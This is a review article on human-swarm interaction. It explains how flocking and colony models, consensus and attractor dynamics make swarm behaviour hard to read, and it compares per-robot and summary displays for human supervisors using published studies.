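# Conveying the collective state and intent of robot swarms to human supervisors

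## What is a robot swarm, and what must its supervisor know?

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots, often 50 or more, that act together through local interactions without a central controller. Each robot senses its surroundings, exchanges signals with nearby robots and follows a short set of rules. Engineers borrowed the idea from flocks of birds, schools of fish and colonies of insects, and they hope to use swarms for exploration, environmental monitoring and disaster response. A swarm can keep working after losing some of its robots, and it can grow without a redesign. But no robot tracks what the whole swarm is doing, and the human supervisor needs to know this. Human-swarm interaction is the study of how people can observe and steer swarms.

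### Swarms and planned teams

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, distinguishes swarms from other multi-robot systems by whether the robots plan. In other systems, robots have explicit goals, form individual and group plans, and can differ in abilities and roles. A swarm runs on distributed algorithms, and its behaviour is emergent, meaning that it is a group pattern not contained in any single robot's instructions. A swarm robot on its own could probably achieve nothing useful. The survey gives no minimum size, so 50 robots is only a rule of thumb. The distinction between swarms and multi-robot systems has also long been loose. For example, an early taxonomy of multi-robot systems used the two terms interchangeably.

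When a planned team of robots searches a building, its software divides up the floor plan and assigns a part to each robot. A supervisor who wonders why robot 7 is in the north corridor can look up the assignment. A swarm can cover the same building if every robot moves away from walls and from other robots. Kolling and colleagues describe experiments of this kind, in which 100 robots spread through a realistic office environment until they came to rest. Robot 7 may well end up in the north corridor this way too, but the only explanation is the combined effect of all the walls and robots it moved away from en route.

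### Spatial swarms

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, distinguish spatial swarms from colonies. Spatial swarms mainly move together, as a flock does, by following local rules of repulsion, alignment and attraction.

Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated these rules in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (2002), in a form that swarm engineers have since used widely. Each individual is surrounded by three concentric zones and responds to the neighbours in them every tenth of a second. If any neighbours are in the innermost zone, the individual turns away from them and ignores all others. Otherwise, it turns to match the direction of neighbours in the middle zone and to approach those in the outer one, giving both tendencies equal weight. The model also includes a small random error and a limit on turning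 speed. There is no leader, and no individual has information about the shape of the group.

Depending on the widths of the zones, these rules produce four kinds of group: a loose cluster that goes nowhere, a ring that circles an empty centre, a mobile flock whose members keep changing places, and a rigid flock that travels in nearly straight lines. Couzin and colleagues told them apart with two numbers. Polarization is the length of the average of the members' unit heading vectors, so it is 1 when all members point the same way and close to 0 when their headings cancel out. Angular momentum measures how strongly the group rotates about its centre. The ring has low polarization and high angular momentum, while a flock has the reverse. Both numbers describe the group as a whole, so an observer can't determine either by watching a single member.

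The changes between patterns are abrupt. As the simulated individuals gradually widened their alignment zone, the cluster became a ring when the zone's radius reached about 1.5 times the repulsion radius, and the ring became a flock beyond about 2.5 times. When they narrowed the zone again, the group stayed a flock down to about 1.5 and then became a cluster without forming a ring. Two groups with the same rules and settings can therefore behave differently because of their different pasts, even though no member has any record of that past. These results come from a simulation, but *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* points to observations of real animals in which a minor change, in speed for instance, suddenly altered the state of the group. Even a supervisor who knows every robot's program completely cannot tell from that alone what the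 swarm is doing.

### Colonies

The members of a colony return to a hub, where they share information and decide together. Ants and bees are the usual models. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues study robot swarms modeled on these colonies. The best-known example of a colony deciding together is the honeybees' search for a new nest.

The bees leave their old home and settle in a hanging cluster, typically on a branch. About 3 percent of them, according to Fordham University's report of a talk by the biologist Thomas Seeley, fly out as scouts. A scout that finds a promising cavity comes back and performs a waggle dance, which conveys where the site is and, through its intensity, how good it is. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it in turn. *The neglected bee trees*, a study of wild-living colonies in German beech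 forests, notes that each bee stops dancing after a while however good her site is, so a site remains a candidate only if it keeps attracting new dancers. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* uses a model in which the share of bees committed to a site grows through discovery and recruitment, and shrinks as bees lose interest or receive stop signals from supporters of rival sites.

The swarm decides when the supporters of one site reach a quorum, which can be as few as 15 scouts in a swarm of 4,000. Scouts then rouse the cluster with short rising sounds and zigzag runs, which *Initiation of Absconding-Swarm Emigration in the Social Wasp Polybia occidentalis* describes for comparison with wasps. Within minutes all the bees are in the air, and the colony becomes a spatial swarm. The vast majority of the flying bees do not know the destination. In *A model of spatial sorting in animal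 groups*, Merrifield, Myerscough and Weber investigate how a few informed bees can guide the rest while all follow rules of avoidance, attraction and alignment.

Engineers call this kind of choice, among n options, a best-of-n decision. Hardly any bee compares the sites herself. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* reports that most bees never visit a site, and most of those that do see only one. An outsider can still follow the decision because the bees dance on the surface of the cluster. *The neglected bee trees* describes how researchers read the dances of three experimental swarms in August 2017 to find out where the bees might move. A hub like this gives an observer a place to look, which a flock lacks.

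### How robots reach agreement

Robots in a flock need a common heading, and they can reach one by averaging. Suppose four robots in a line have headings of 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and each is in contact only with the robots next to it. In every round, each robot replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. In the first round, robot 1 averages 0 and 30 and gets 15, while robot 2 averages 0, 30 and 60 and stays at 30.

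| Round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Gap between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 35 | 55 | 67.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 28.75 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 61.25 | 32.5 |

The headings approach 45 degrees slowly, and after ten rounds the end robots still differ by about three and a half degrees. If all four could hear one another, each would have 45 after a single round. Roboticists use the term "consensus" for agreement reached through repeated local exchange. (Real systems average direction vectors instead of plain numbers, since the plain average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, the opposite of the right answer.) Someone who watched only robot 2 during the first round would see no change and might conclude that nothing was happening.

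How quickly a swarm agrees depends on which robots can communicate with each other. Algebraic connectivity measures how well these links join the group into one network. It is calculated from the network's Laplacian matrix, a table with a row and a column for each robot. The diagonal entries are each robot's number of neighbours, and the other entries are −1 where two robots share a link and 0 where they don't. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches certain patterns of values without changing their shape, and the second-smallest eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity. For the line of four robots, it is about 0.59. Linking the two end robots turns the line into a ring and raises the value to 2, and the gap between the most distant headings then drops from 90 degrees to 30 in one round. If every robot is linked to every other, the value is 4. Higher values generally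 mean faster agreement, though the correspondence with speed is exact only for some versions of the averaging rule.

A value of zero means that the network has broken into pieces. If the middle link of the original line is cut, robots 1 and 2 settle at 15 degrees while robots 3 and 4 settle at 75. Each robot agrees perfectly with every neighbour it can still reach, but the two pairs drive apart, so a supervisor can detect the split only by viewing the whole group. Kolling and colleagues single out this kind of fragmentation as a concern.

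### Why people supervise swarms

Kolling and colleagues give three reasons why a swarm that organises itself still needs a person. A person can notice and make up for shortcomings in the robots' software, can have information that the robots lack, and can tell them when the mission's goals change. For example, a fire officer may have heard from a survivor that one wing is empty, which no robot's sensors will reveal. Barca, in *A review of human swarm interaction*, adds that someone must take responsibility for decisions in high-risk tasks. Unlike the others, this reason would hold even if the person never improved the result.

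Whether human control improves the result depends on the setting. Kolling's lecture slides, *Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe an experiment in which 32 participants directed simulated robots to collect information across several maps. In open terrain, a simple swarm with no human control did better than the participants. The participants coped well with the more complicated maps, where the swarm's standard behaviours lose their performance guarantees. Kolling advises designers to "view the operator also as a disturbance to the autonomy and system".

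The supervisor's role is supervisory control, which means setting goals, monitoring progress and intervening occasionally while the robots handle the moment-to-moment work. On the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-point scale of automation, where 1 leaves everything to the human and 10 everything to the machine, Kolling and colleagues place swarms at 7 or above. They explain the appeal of swarms by how the supervisor's effort grows with the number of robots. If robots work independently and each needs attention in turn, effort grows in proportion to their number. If robots depend on one another but cannot coordinate on their own, as when several must push one box, effort grows faster than their number. A self-coordinating swarm can take one command, such as a region drawn on a map, and the effort is the same for 20 robots as for 2,000. This advantage shrinks when the supervisor has to split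 the swarm into subgroups, which happens in most of the realistic scenarios their survey covers.

### What the supervisor needs to know

A person can supervise on these terms only if the system is transparent, meaning that the person can understand its state, its reasons and its likely future. In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues use transparency as an umbrella term for interpretability, explainability and predictability, while Roundtree and colleagues stress that the information must also be easy to use. When they wrote, they found only six evaluations of transparency with spatial swarms and one with colonies.

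Transparency should give the supervisor situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided in 1995 into perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what comes next. For example, a supervisor perceives that the robots on the left of the screen have slowed down, comprehends that the swarm is about to split, and projects that half of it will soon be out of radio range.

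In 2014, Chen and colleagues turned this division into a guide for designers, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes its three levels. At level 1, an agent shows its current state, goals and plans. At level 2, it also shows its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. At level 3, it adds the outcomes it projects, with their likelihood and uncertainty. The model assumes an agent that has goals and reasoning to show.

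For a swarm, the supervisor's needs come down to a handful of questions.

1. What is the collective state now? This covers the group's position, spread, connectedness, health and degree of agreement. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) names alignment, grouping and coverage as measures that condense such information.
2. Which way is it changing? In the four-robot example a gap of 60 degrees is good news if it was 90 a moment ago and bad news if it was 45.
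3. Where is it heading? The outcome towards which the group's dynamics lead is the swarm's intent, in the only sense in which a swarm need have one. People can learn to anticipate it to some degree. In one study in the survey by Kolling and colleagues, participants had to pick whichever of two behaviours would make a swarm cover more ground, and their share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 percent over 50 trials.
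4. What are the exceptions? Averages hide them. The two pairs of robots that settled at 15 and 75 degrees have an average heading of 45, which is the heading of none of them.
5. Is there anything to do? A command can interrupt robots that are still sorting themselves out, and some swarms do better if the supervisor lets them settle first, a property known as neglect benevolence. The supervisor therefore has to judge whether an untidy swarm is in trouble or merely unfinished.

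## Why does transparency for a single agent fail for a swarm?

The SAT model suits a system in which one agent makes the plans, even if that agent manages several robots. In *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management*, Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2016) conclude that the human needs to be aware of the intelligent agent's intent, reasoning and predicted outcomes, which correspond closely to the model's three levels. A swarm has no such agent, and having every robot report at all three levels instead fails at each level for a different reason.

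### Level 1: too many states to read

If 100 robots each report their position, heading, speed and battery charge, and a supervisor needs two seconds to take in each report, taking them all in requires 200 seconds. *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors* (Brown, Kerman and Goodrich, 2014) allowed simulated swarms of 100 robots the same 200 seconds to change from one pattern of movement to another. The supervisor could therefore finish with a list of states that never existed at the same time.

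Researchers use the term "cognitive complexity" for how a supervisor's effort grows with the number of robots, n. In *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011) use labels from Lewis's work: O(1) for constant effort, O(n) for proportional growth and O(>n) for faster growth.

For independent robots, the O(n) case, the number that one person can manage is called the fan-out. It equals the time a robot can work acceptably without attention divided by the time it needs when attended, plus one for the robot being served. A robot that can be left for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention gives a fan-out of 60/10 + 1 = 7. For one person to supervise 200 robots at 10 seconds each, every robot would have to work unattended for 1,990 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Goodrich and colleagues cite a survey of existing systems that ranged from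 three or more people for one Predator drone to one person for ten or twelve Tomahawk missiles. Fan-out was much higher when the machines acted on their own and people stepped in only for exceptions.

Reports from every robot raise the supervisor's work from O(1) to O(n) or worse. If the supervisor also has to check how the robots work together, the work grows with the number of pairs, which is 45 for 10 robots and 4,950 for 100.

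### Level 2: local reasons do not explain the pattern

Even a faster reader, or a computer that condensed the reports, would still face the second problem, which is that one robot's explanation can fit different collective behaviours. In the 2014 simulations, each robot turns towards a desired direction that it works out by adding up three tendencies: away from robots within 1 unit of distance, into line with robots within 8 units, and towards every robot it can see. A full explanation of one left turn might be that the nearby robots are heading further left and that most of the visible robots are also on the left. That explanation fits both a robot in a circling ring and a robot in a flock that is veering left.

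Asking for the neighbours' reasons does not help. In a ring, each robot turns partly because its neighbours are turning, so tracing the reasons leads back to the first robot.

A swarm can also settle into more than one pattern under the same rules. Brown and colleagues varied the radius within which robots align from 0 to 30 units, and ran 100 simulations of 200 seconds at each value, starting from random positions and headings. At a radius of 8 units, rings and flocks formed about equally often, although the runs differed only in the robots' starting arrangement and in chance events along the way.

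Both patterns are attractors, which are states that a system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. A swarm that begins in the ring's basin ends up circling, but a large enough push can move it into the flock's basin. Couzin and colleagues had obtained different patterns at the same setting by widening or narrowing the alignment zone beforehand, whereas the setting stayed fixed throughout the runs at 8 units.

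Mathematical analysis also supports this. In *Spatial Models of Bistability in Biological Collectives*, Paley, Leonard and colleagues (2007) analysed a model of self-propelled particles with Lyapunov methods, which establish stability by finding a quantity that shrinks as the system settles. They found that the particles can either circle or travel in parallel when the radius of alignment is smaller than the radius of the circle.

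A swarm's pattern also depends on how many members it has. In simulations by Couzin and colleagues, the range of settings that produced rings tended to shrink as groups got smaller. A swarm near the edge of that range might therefore change its pattern after losing robots, even though every survivor still follows the same program. The program also did not determine which way a ring rotated, since the direction was random.

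### Level 3: single forecasts do not add up to an outcome

At level 3, each robot would report where it expects to be. Suppose robots are moving around a ring with a radius of 10 metres at 5 metres per second, and each projects its current heading four seconds ahead. Every projected position is then 20 metres along a tangent, about 22 metres from the centre. Plotted together, the forecasts show the swarm more than doubling in width, even though the ring stays the same size.

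Robots could do better by projecting their current rate of turn as well as their heading, and their forecasts would then trace the circle correctly for as long as the ring lasted. But each robot's next turn depends on its neighbours' next turns, so its forecast has to include assumptions about all the others. *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* describes how an animal's response to a predator or a sign of food spreads swiftly through its group and alters the collective motion. A robot on the far side of a swarm cannot detect such a change until it spreads that far. Its forecast may be sound given what it has sensed, but wrong because of something another robot sensed a second ago.

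A computer with every robot's position and heading could simulate the whole swarm to forecast what the group would do, but no robot would have made that forecast.

### Treating the group as the agent

A natural reply is that designers should have applied the three levels to the swarm as a whole rather than to single robots, since the levels don't require an agent to be one machine. Level 1 could cover the group's pattern, position and spread, level 2 the interactions that keep it in that pattern, and level 3 the pattern and place it is moving towards. Swarm intent would replace a single agent's goal.

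*Swarm Transparency* (Adams, Chen and Goodrich, 2018) is a two-page conference paper by Chen, who led the work on the SAT model, and two specialists in human-swarm interaction. In a talk whose examples included heterogeneous swarms, Adams used "transparency" to cover whatever a person needs to understand a system's intent, plans and reasoning. That definition applies equally to a group and a single robot.

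*Transparency* (Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams, 2019) gives a fuller treatment. It identifies the factors that affect transparency, or are affected by it, in other human-machine systems, and considers the difficulties of applying the resulting criteria to spatial swarms. It criticises earlier swarm research for assuming perfect communication. Real swarms will fall short of this because bandwidth is limited, people can process only so much information about so many robots, and emergent behaviour varies with the environment. Treating the group as the agent therefore does not remove the communication problem, because someone or something must still assemble the group's state from incomplete reports.

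The architecture of Hepworth and colleagues is more general. It connects transparency to situation awareness and, through that, to trustworthy teaming between people and swarms. It also separates interpretability, explainability and predictability, which is useful because a swarm can have one without another. For example, a supervisor may learn from experience that a ring of robots holds steady for a long time, and so predict it well without knowing why it does. The architecture organises requirements, but it does not establish that people understand a swarm better when a system meets them.

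Existing displays cover some levels better than others. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reviews radial displays that provide level 1 by showing, for instance, the directions robots took when they left the hub. The displays provide level 3 by stretching towards the side with more support, which indicates the group's likely heading. None of the review's examples of radial displays has a comparable feature for level 2.

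*Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016) gives the most developed defence of treating the group as the unit. It argues that people working with a swarm fundamentally perceive its collective state. Describing a swarm by its attractors reduces 100 robots, each with two coordinates and a heading (300 numbers in all), to a system with two states, ring and flock. The supervisor has to know which state the swarm is in and what would move it to the other.

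If they are right, a person should be able to recognise the state from a few robots. Brown and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for this. From plots of the robots' tracks, they judged that an observer could tell a ring from a flock by watching 20 percent of the robots for two time steps, or 2 percent for 20 time steps. They also built a simple statistical classifier that used only the turning rates and neighbour counts of sampled robots. In a swarm of 100, it distinguished clockwise rings, counterclockwise rings and flocks with high accuracy, even with noisy data. This makes the level 1 problem much easier, but only if the possible patterns are known in advance. For example, two robots that keep turning left are good evidence of a ring if the only alternative is a flock that flies straight.

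Their evidence from people is a study in which 33 participants steered four simulated flocks at once, with only one flock on the screen at a time. Participants tried to keep each flock within 5 degrees of a target heading that changed over time. They could influence only some of the robots and see even fewer. Pilot tests had suggested that people took too long to judge a flock's direction from a handful of moving robots, so the screen also showed an estimate of the heading, with lines marking its uncertainty.

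To predict how many flocks a person could manage, the researchers added observation time to the fan-out formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + observation time) + 1

In the easiest condition, a flock could go about 19.25 seconds without attention and needed about 5.5 seconds of observation and steering. This gives 4.5 flocks, rounded down to 4. A flock counted as managed if it was on course for at least half of the measured time. Participants rated their own workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, where higher numbers mean more demanding work.

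| Robots steered and seen, of 100 | Target heading | Flocks predicted | Flocks managed | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 20 | steadier | 4 | 2.93 | 220 |
| 70 and 20 | less steady | 2 | 1.72 | 254 |
| 40 and 2 | steadier | 2 | 1.48 | 286 |
| 40 and 2 | less steady | 1 | 0.51 | 324 |

By the researchers' count, a person who manages 2.93 flocks of 100 is managing nearly 300 robots. This overstates the advantage over supervising robots one by one, because keeping a flock on a heading is much simpler than directing 300 machines. Still, nobody could have managed that many robots by attending to each in turn. The formula ranked the conditions by difficulty roughly correctly, but it overestimated how many flocks participants could manage in every condition. In the hardest one, they managed half a flock on average. In the two middle conditions, participants kept a similar number of flocks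 on course but found the work harder when they could see and steer fewer robots, a difference that fan-out did not capture.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. If people perceive swarms through collective states, those states should be stable and recognisable, and people should be able to switch and steer them. Evidence for these predictions is consistent with the claim but does not prove it, and they never measured perception directly. They also leave open how far the idea extends to robots with a goal beyond forming a geometric pattern. The study tested the reply under the conditions most favourable to it, since each swarm was a single cohesive flock and participants knew this.

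### Splits, transitions and hidden disagreement

Treating a swarm as a single agent works only while the swarm stays together. Couzin and colleagues found that their simulated groups broke up more than half the time when the zones of alignment and attraction were both fairly narrow. Breakups became common at every setting once the blind area behind each individual grew to about 130 degrees. Because the pattern depends on group size, they analysed only the groups that stayed whole, so the familiar list of ring, flock and cluster describes only swarms that did not break up.

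A supervisor's own commands can split a swarm. In the simulations by Goodrich and colleagues, a person steered the swarm through leader robots that the others followed. If the ordinary robots switched to a special response near a leader, the person had strong influence but changed the group's structure. A follow-up by Goodrich, Kerman and colleagues, *What Types of Interactions do Bio-Inspired Robot Swarms and Flocks Afford* (2012), found that this response forced the swarm into a single flocking structure. Without it, the swarm kept its structure, but the person needed several leaders and risked breaking the group apart.

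Kolling notes that after a split, each subgroup acts like one robot in an ordinary multi-robot system, so control goes from O(1) to O(k) for k subgroups. Five subgroups are still far easier to follow than 200 robots if the supervisor knows there are five, but group-level measures may not reveal the split. For example, if the eastern half of a flock flies north and the western half flies south, the two headings cancel and polarization is 0. Both halves are also moving counterclockwise around their common centre, so angular momentum is close to 1. A flock circling in a ring would produce the same two values.

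A classifier that relied on these two numbers would label the swarm a stable ring while it was splitting in two. Once the halves were far apart, angular momentum would drop too, and the numbers would resemble those of a loose cluster. Algebraic connectivity would show the split only after the last communication link between the halves had broken. A display that first sorted the robots by position and heading could show it earlier.

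Transitions between patterns cause problems even when the swarm stays together. Brown and colleagues classed a swarm as a ring if its polarization was below 0.25 and its angular momentum above 0.75, and as a flock if the reverse held. States that met neither definition had no label. In their tests, an idealised simulated operator tried to turn one pattern into the other by influencing 10 to 100 of the 100 robots. The operator stopped after 200 seconds, and the swarm then had 50 seconds to settle.

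When the operator drew a ring towards a distant point by attraction, the swarm became a flock, but the influenced robots gradually pulled ahead and stretched it. Once the influence ended, the swarm usually turned back into a ring. When the operator tried to make a ring by changing the robots' headings, many swarms did not qualify as rings during the attempt because influenced robots were circling in different directions, but they formed proper rings when left alone. A supervisor who saw an accurate label during the influence would have concluded that the first attempt had succeeded and the second had failed. The supervisor needed to know how close the swarm was to the edge of its basin, which neither of the two numbers measures.

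Disagreement within a cohesive group is even harder to see. If 90 of 100 robots fly exactly east and the other ten fly exactly north, polarization is about 0.91, well above the threshold for a flock. A swarm with no factions has the same polarization if its headings scatter randomly around east with a standard deviation of about 25 degrees. That scatter may be ordinary noise, but the ten robots flying north could be faulty or could have sensed something the others missed.

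Whether so few robots matter depends on the rules the robots follow. Brown and colleagues also tested a version in which ordinary robots gave priority to human-influenced neighbours whenever enough were nearby. As the swarm grew from 100 to 400 robots, the number that had to be influenced to reliably change its pattern stayed roughly constant. The researchers point out that malfunctioning or hostile robots could exploit the same mechanism. A minority able to redirect the swarm therefore becomes a smaller share of it as the swarm grows, and harder to detect in an average. Ten robots flying at right angles to the rest lower polarization to 0.91 in a swarm of 100, but only to 0.98 in a swarm of 400.

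## Should a display show every robot or a summary?

An individual display, which draws each robot, would show the ten robots flying north as ten marks moving at right angles to the rest, but the supervisor would still have to spot them among 100 or 400 others. A summary display replaces the robots with a shape, icon, density map or number describing the group. The supervisor has less to read, but sees only the information the designer chose to include.

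Most displays that show every robot draw each one as a circle, according to a review by Roundtree and colleagues, and some add a line for its heading. Colour can show a robot's condition. The tablet interface in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) draws active robots in dark blue, trapped ones in yellow and disabled ones in light blue. The study's 31 participants could free a trapped robot by swiping near it, so the display had to show where that robot was.

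Summary displays vary much more.

| Form | What it shows | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid with ellipse | Average position, and the size and direction of the spread | Gaps, clusters and all individual positions |
| Convex hull | The outer boundary of the group | Everything inside the boundary, including empty areas |
| Density map | How many robots are in each area | Headings, and which robot is which |
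| Glyph | Several group quantities in one icon, such as power, task and number of robots | The group's shape, and differences between robots |
| State icon | How many robots are in each state, such as searching or committed | Where the robots are |

### What an ellipse can and cannot show

To draw the ellipse, a computer needs the mean and the covariance of the robots' positions. If pᵢ is the position of robot i, written as a column of two coordinates, and n is the number of robots, then

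m = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

C = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − m)(pᵢ − m)ᵀ

The mean, m, is the centroid. The covariance matrix, C, is a table with two rows and two columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances, which are the average squared distances from the centroid measured east-west and north-south. The other entry, which appears twice, is positive if the robots further east also tend to be further north. The eigenvectors of C give the directions of the ellipse's two axes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the standard deviations along them. An ellipse drawn at k standard deviations consists of all points p for which

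(p − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (p − m) = k²

Suppose four robots are at (30, 30), (−30, −30), (10, −10) and (−10, 10), in metres east and north of a landmark. Their centroid is the landmark. Both variances are 500 and the covariance is 400, so the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 900 and 100. At one standard deviation, the ellipse reaches 30 metres from the centre to the north-east and south-west, and 10 metres to the north-west and south-east. In a swarm whose positions are normally distributed, an ellipse at one standard deviation contains about 39 percent of the robots, and one at two standard deviations contains about 86 percent. A supervisor who doesn't know which ellipse is displayed may misjudge how widely the swarm is spread.

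The ellipse takes only five numbers however many robots there are, which helps when radio bandwidth is scarce. The robots can compute these numbers themselves, using the same kind of local averaging that brings headings into agreement. Each robot starts with the values x, y, x², y² and xy, where x and y are its coordinates, and repeatedly averages them with its neighbors' values. If the weights preserve the overall average, every robot ends up with all five swarm averages, and the supervisor can get the ellipse from any one robot.

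A summary that shows only the swarm's mean position and spread has a serious drawback, which is that it can hide a split. If 200 robots are on an east-west road, 100 of them at −50 metres and 100 at +50, their mean position is 0 and their standard deviation is 50 metres. A single group scattered around 0 in a bell curve with the same standard deviation would produce the same ellipse on the display. That group would have about 16 robots within 5 metres of the centre, but the split swarm has none there, even though the centroid marks that spot as the swarm's position.

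A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every robot, cannot distinguish a different pair of swarms. It runs from −50 to +50 metres both for the split swarm and for 200 robots spaced evenly between those points. The ellipse separates these two cases because evenly spaced robots would have a standard deviation of only about 29 metres. The hull separates the split swarm from the bell-shaped group, whose outermost robots would typically be more than 130 metres from the centre. Drawing both shapes would expose the split, because the standard deviation along a line reaches its maximum, half the distance between the outermost robots, only when half of the robots are at each end.

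Hulls are also sensitive to stragglers. If 199 robots fill a square with sides of 100 metres and one robot drifts a kilometre straight out from the middle of one side, the area of the hull grows from 10,000 to 60,000 square metres. An ellipse reacts less, but it still exaggerates the swarm's spread and leaves out the straggler. The standard deviation in the straggler's direction rises from 29 to about 79 metres, and even an ellipse drawn at two standard deviations stops far short of the missing robot.

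A density map, which blurs each robot's mark over a small area and adds up the results, shows the split better if the blur is narrow enough. With a bell-shaped blur, the two groups on the road appear as two bright spots if the standard deviation is below 50 metres and merge into one if it is larger. The straggler remains on the map but may be too faint to see. If the brightest cell holds 50 robots, a cell with one robot is only 2 percent as bright.

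Glyphs and state icons leave out all or most information about position, but they show facts that a map of positions does not contain. An average inside a glyph can still mislead. If 190 robots have 80 percent of their charge and ten have none, the average is 76 percent, which looks healthy.

### Four colonies on two displays

In the fullest comparison of the two kinds of display, by Roundtree and colleagues, each participant supervised four colonies of 200 simulated aircraft over an urban area of about 2 square kilometres. Every colony had to find the best site within 500 metres of its hub, move there and then do the same again. The participant could encourage support for a site, rule a site out or order a colony to move to a site once enough aircraft supported it.

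The individual display drew each of the 800 aircraft as a dot. The dot was yellow if the aircraft had no preference yet, green if it favoured a site, and blue if it was committed or already moving. The sites were green boxes, with better sites shown brighter. A dot's colour didn't indicate which site the aircraft favoured, so participants had to infer this from the streams of dots or open a pop-up window with the numbers.

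The summary display showed each colony as a box divided into quarters, one for each state: uncommitted, favouring, committed and executing. A quarter grew brighter as more aircraft entered that state. Each site's icon had a green part for the site's value and a blue part for its support from the colony that backed it most. This display, too, had pop-up windows with exact numbers.

The analysis covered each participant's first 12 decisions, with 28 participants per display. A decision counted as easy if good sites were near the hub and hard if they were far away. During the task, participants answered questions at the three levels of situation awareness, such as which colonies were investigating a site (perception), which colony had given it majority support (comprehension) and whether support for the site would fall (projection).

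| Measure | Individual display | Summary display |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Perception questions | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Comprehension questions | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Projection questions | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Best site chosen | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Best site chosen, easy decisions | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Best site chosen, hard decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% |
| Time per decision | 4.32 min | 3.97 min |
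| Average value of chosen site (67 to 100) | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| Overall workload | 62.1 | 57.1 |
| Mental demand | 19.3 | 23.6 |

The differences in questions answered, best sites chosen and decision time were all statistically significant. Without a supervisor, the simulated colonies chose the best site about 74 percent of the time and took 4.8 minutes to decide. Participants with the individual display sped the colonies up but raised their rate of choosing the best site by only one to four percentage points, depending on how the decisions are grouped. Participants with the summary display raised it by 14 to 18 points.

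The practical benefit was smaller than those percentages suggest, because the wrong choices were usually still good sites. The average value of the chosen site differed by less than two points between the displays, which was not significant. Participants with the summary display also ruled out the best available site somewhat more often, but that difference could have been due to chance too.

The workload results are harder to interpret. Mental demand was significantly higher with the summary display, perhaps because people had to work out from icons what they could otherwise have watched. Total workload was lower, but nearly all of that difference comes from the performance item, one of six on the questionnaire. Without it, the two totals are almost equal, at about 51 and 52. Roundtree and colleagues take the individual display's higher score on this item to mean that its users thought they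 had done better. On the standard NASA-TLX form, however, the performance scale runs from perfect to failure, and a high score adds to workload. That would mean that users of the summary display felt more successful, which fits both their results and the slightly higher ratings they gave their own performance after the trial.

### Clutter and pop-up windows

The measurements don't support reduced clutter as the explanation for the summary display's success, even though the display removed 800 moving dots from the screen. Roundtree and colleagues defined clutter as the share of the display's area that objects cover. By this measure, the summary display was slightly more cluttered, at about 31 percent compared with 30 percent for the display showing every robot.

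The reason was the pop-up windows. Each dot covered 64 pixels, so all 800 took up 2.5 percent of the screen. One window about a site covered as much as 514 dots, so two covered more than all 800. Participants with the summary display kept more windows open, although they did not click to open or close them more often. Keeping them open was useful because 16 of the 24 questions relied on information from the windows. For instance, the icons showed that a site had support, but not which colony the support came from.

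These figures are estimates. The software did not record where the windows were, so the calculation assumed that they never overlapped other items, and the estimated clutter around a single site could therefore reach 177 percent. The measure also treats a still window and a swarm of moving dots as equivalent if they cover the same area, although they probably affect someone reading the screen differently. At 800 aircraft, people may have struggled more because they can't count moving dots than because the dots covered things up. Covered area itself becomes a problem with larger swarms, since 10,000 dots of the same size would take up 31 percent of the screen. Roundtree and colleagues doubt that people could still read a colony's behaviour from its moving members at that scale.

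### How far to trust the comparison

The two groups came from separate studies, with the individual display tested at Oregon State University and the summary display at Vanderbilt University. The Oregon State researchers recruited 33 people and excluded five, four of them because of software failures. Participants weren't randomly assigned to displays, so the groups could have differed in ways that affected the results. The characteristic most likely to matter was video game skill, which the Oregon State group rated at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the Vanderbilt group, but the Oregon State group still did worse.

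The simulations without a supervisor produced nearly identical accuracy in the two studies, 73.7 and 74.6 percent, and nearly identical decision times, so it is unlikely that one group had easier sites to choose from.

The displays also came from different software and differed in more than the presence of dots. For example, only the summary display outlined a site in blue once its support had passed 30 percent. The tests on choices and decision times treated all 672 decisions as independent, although each person made 12 of them. This exaggerates the certainty of those results, but not of the situation awareness results, which used one score per person.

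Roundtree and colleagues state that participants answered five questions on perception, four on comprehension and three on projection. But the lowest comprehension score in the summary group was 60 percent, which is impossible with four questions. Either the figure is a misprint or the two groups answered different sets of questions.

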